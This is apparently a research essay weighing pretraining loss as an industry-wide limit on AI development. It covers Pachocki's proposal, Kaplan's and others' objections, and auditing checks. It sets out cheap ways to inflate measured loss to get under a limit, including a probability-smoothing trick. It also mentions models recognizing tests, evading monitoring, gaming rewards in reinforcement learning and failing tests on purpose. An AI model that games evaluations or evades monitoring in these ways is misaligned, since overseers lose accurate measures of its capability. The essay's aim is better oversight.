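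Much of the apparent conflict between loss and benchmarks may therefore come from unequal preparation. But this evidence concerns how models rank, not the size of efficiency gains, and the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so differences in model size alone would produce considerable agreement. Each benchmark also needed at least 1,000 training questions. As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge, suitable data is expensive or unavailable for many tasks, and an evaluator may be unable to correct for a developer's private data.

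### The proposal to limit models by loss

Preparing a model for multiple-choice questions improves its loss on ordinary text much less than its scores on those questions, which is one reason to prefer loss as a measure of progress. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed also using loss in a shared limit on AI development. Developers would commit not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. One example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. After the first limit, developers would agree on others.

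Pachocki's main reason is that surprising new capabilities come mostly from compressing text better, which is equivalent to predicting it better. Benchmarks cover only abilities that somebody thought to test, while a falling loss could give warning of others. Pachocki also expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable as models get better at recognizing tests. And loss can serve as a common measure even if AI does much of the research.

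Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on loss does not loosen as algorithms become more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after two years a developer under a fixed compute limit could train a model that would originally have needed nine times that much compute. For this reason, Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, called loss a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, though not necessarily the right one, in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase.

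Pachocki concedes that nobody knows which capabilities will appear at the next levels of loss, and that developers may not be testing for them today. The proposal also does not specify the exact rule. When critics raised problems, three OpenAI employees replied that the company was not making a specific proposal.

### Reinforcement learning under a loss limit

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees problems with using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's scale, a limit of 0.90 would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, even though o3 scored higher on capability.

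A limit would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards results, and models sometimes earn the reward in ways their developers did not intend.

This problem is more serious the further reinforcement learning can go without a better base model. OpenAI's capability scores rose by 22 points in 11 months while its loss barely changed, so a loss limit could take a long time to slow progress. If Ord is right about the rising cost of reinforcement learning, the limit would eventually slow progress more.

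Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" allows for more than one measure, and Kaplan proposes several, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Their positions are therefore closer than they first appear, and differ mainly over how much weight to give to loss.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on LessWrong, objects to any limit that applies only to finished models, because developers could keep improving their methods while it was in force and then make a sudden jump when it ended. Stein-Perlman would restrict AI research as a whole and prefers limits on compute. A compute limit that covered experiments as well as final training runs would slow the search for better methods, but a limit on the size of each run might not.

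### Raising the loss without weakening the model

Kaplan's remaining objection, as oaoage reports it, is that developers can change the loss through the training setup or the format of the test. Several methods would probably cost a developer very little:

- **Learning rate.** A developer could measure the loss before the learning-rate cut that usually lowers it late in pretraining, then make the cut afterwards and call it post-training. Fine-tuned models can do well even without the cut, so the delay need not hurt the finished product.
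- **An added objective.** A developer could add a training objective that makes the model worse at predicting one narrow kind of text, such as the kind in the test.
- **Formatting.** Unusual spacing, or leaving out the marker that normally opens a document, can make the test text harder to predict.

An even simpler trick shows how little a higher loss can mean. Suppose a developer changes every probability p to

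$$p' = 0.95\,p + \frac{0.05}{V},$$

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This gives 5% of the probability equally to all tokens. The loss rises by about 0.05, enough to move a model from 0.69 to 0.74, but the order of the tokens stays the same. A model that always picks the most probable token would write exactly the same answers. At OpenAI's 2026 pace, 0.05 is about four months of progress, and the developer could remove the change as soon as the test was over.

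If the limit applied to loss per token, switching to a tokenizer with longer tokens would have a similar effect. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. The OpenAI employees correctly replied that adjusting for this is not hard, since measuring loss in bits per byte removes most of the difference.

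Commentators disagree about how serious manipulation would be. Stein-Perlman thinks a developer could easily raise perplexity with only trivial harm to the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that it would be easy to deliberately sabotage a model's performance on a particular dataset. Loss seems fairly robust if developers are only trying to look good. But a limit would give them a reason to raise their loss, so its designers should assume that some will try.

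*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) proposes replacing perplexity with tests of whether models complete tasks, respect limits on their access and behave safely in isolated environments. These tests are more closely related to the danger, but a model can fail one on purpose.

### Costs and checks

| Distortion | Cost to the developer | Useful checks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score too high | Low, since a little training on similar tasks may be enough | New private questions, a changed format, equal fine-tuning |
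| Benchmark score too low | Very low, since the model only has to give wrong answers | Fine-tuning on correct answers, then retesting |
| Loss too low | High on unseen text, low on leaked text | New text chosen by outsiders, bits per byte |
| Loss too high | Low | Several text formats, brief further training, then retesting |

Loss on unseen text is hard to lower dishonestly because a model's probabilities must add up to 1. Giving one token more probability leaves less for the others, so the average loss falls only if the model predicts the text better. This protection is weaker when a developer tests its own model on its own text, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Outsiders can't tell whether similar text was in the training data, or whether the developer calculated the loss correctly.

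To detect an artificially high loss, an auditor could adapt equal fine-tuning by training the base model a little further on ordinary text, with a falling learning rate, and measuring the loss again. A large drop after very little training would suggest that the original figure understated the model's ability. The auditor would also need to calculate the loss from the model itself, since a developer could alter the reported probabilities.

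Successful reinforcement learning can produce high capability scores alongside a high loss, so this pattern does not prove manipulation. Fine-tuning the base model on benchmark tasks could help distinguish the two. If the model then did much better than other base models with the same loss, the reported loss would be suspect, although better training data could also explain the gap.

These checks require access that outsiders rarely have. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several independent organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. The evaluators would track measures such as how the company divides its compute. With detailed enough figures, they could tell whether a developer under a loss limit was shifting effort from pretraining to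 reinforcement learning, even if every loss it reported was accurate.
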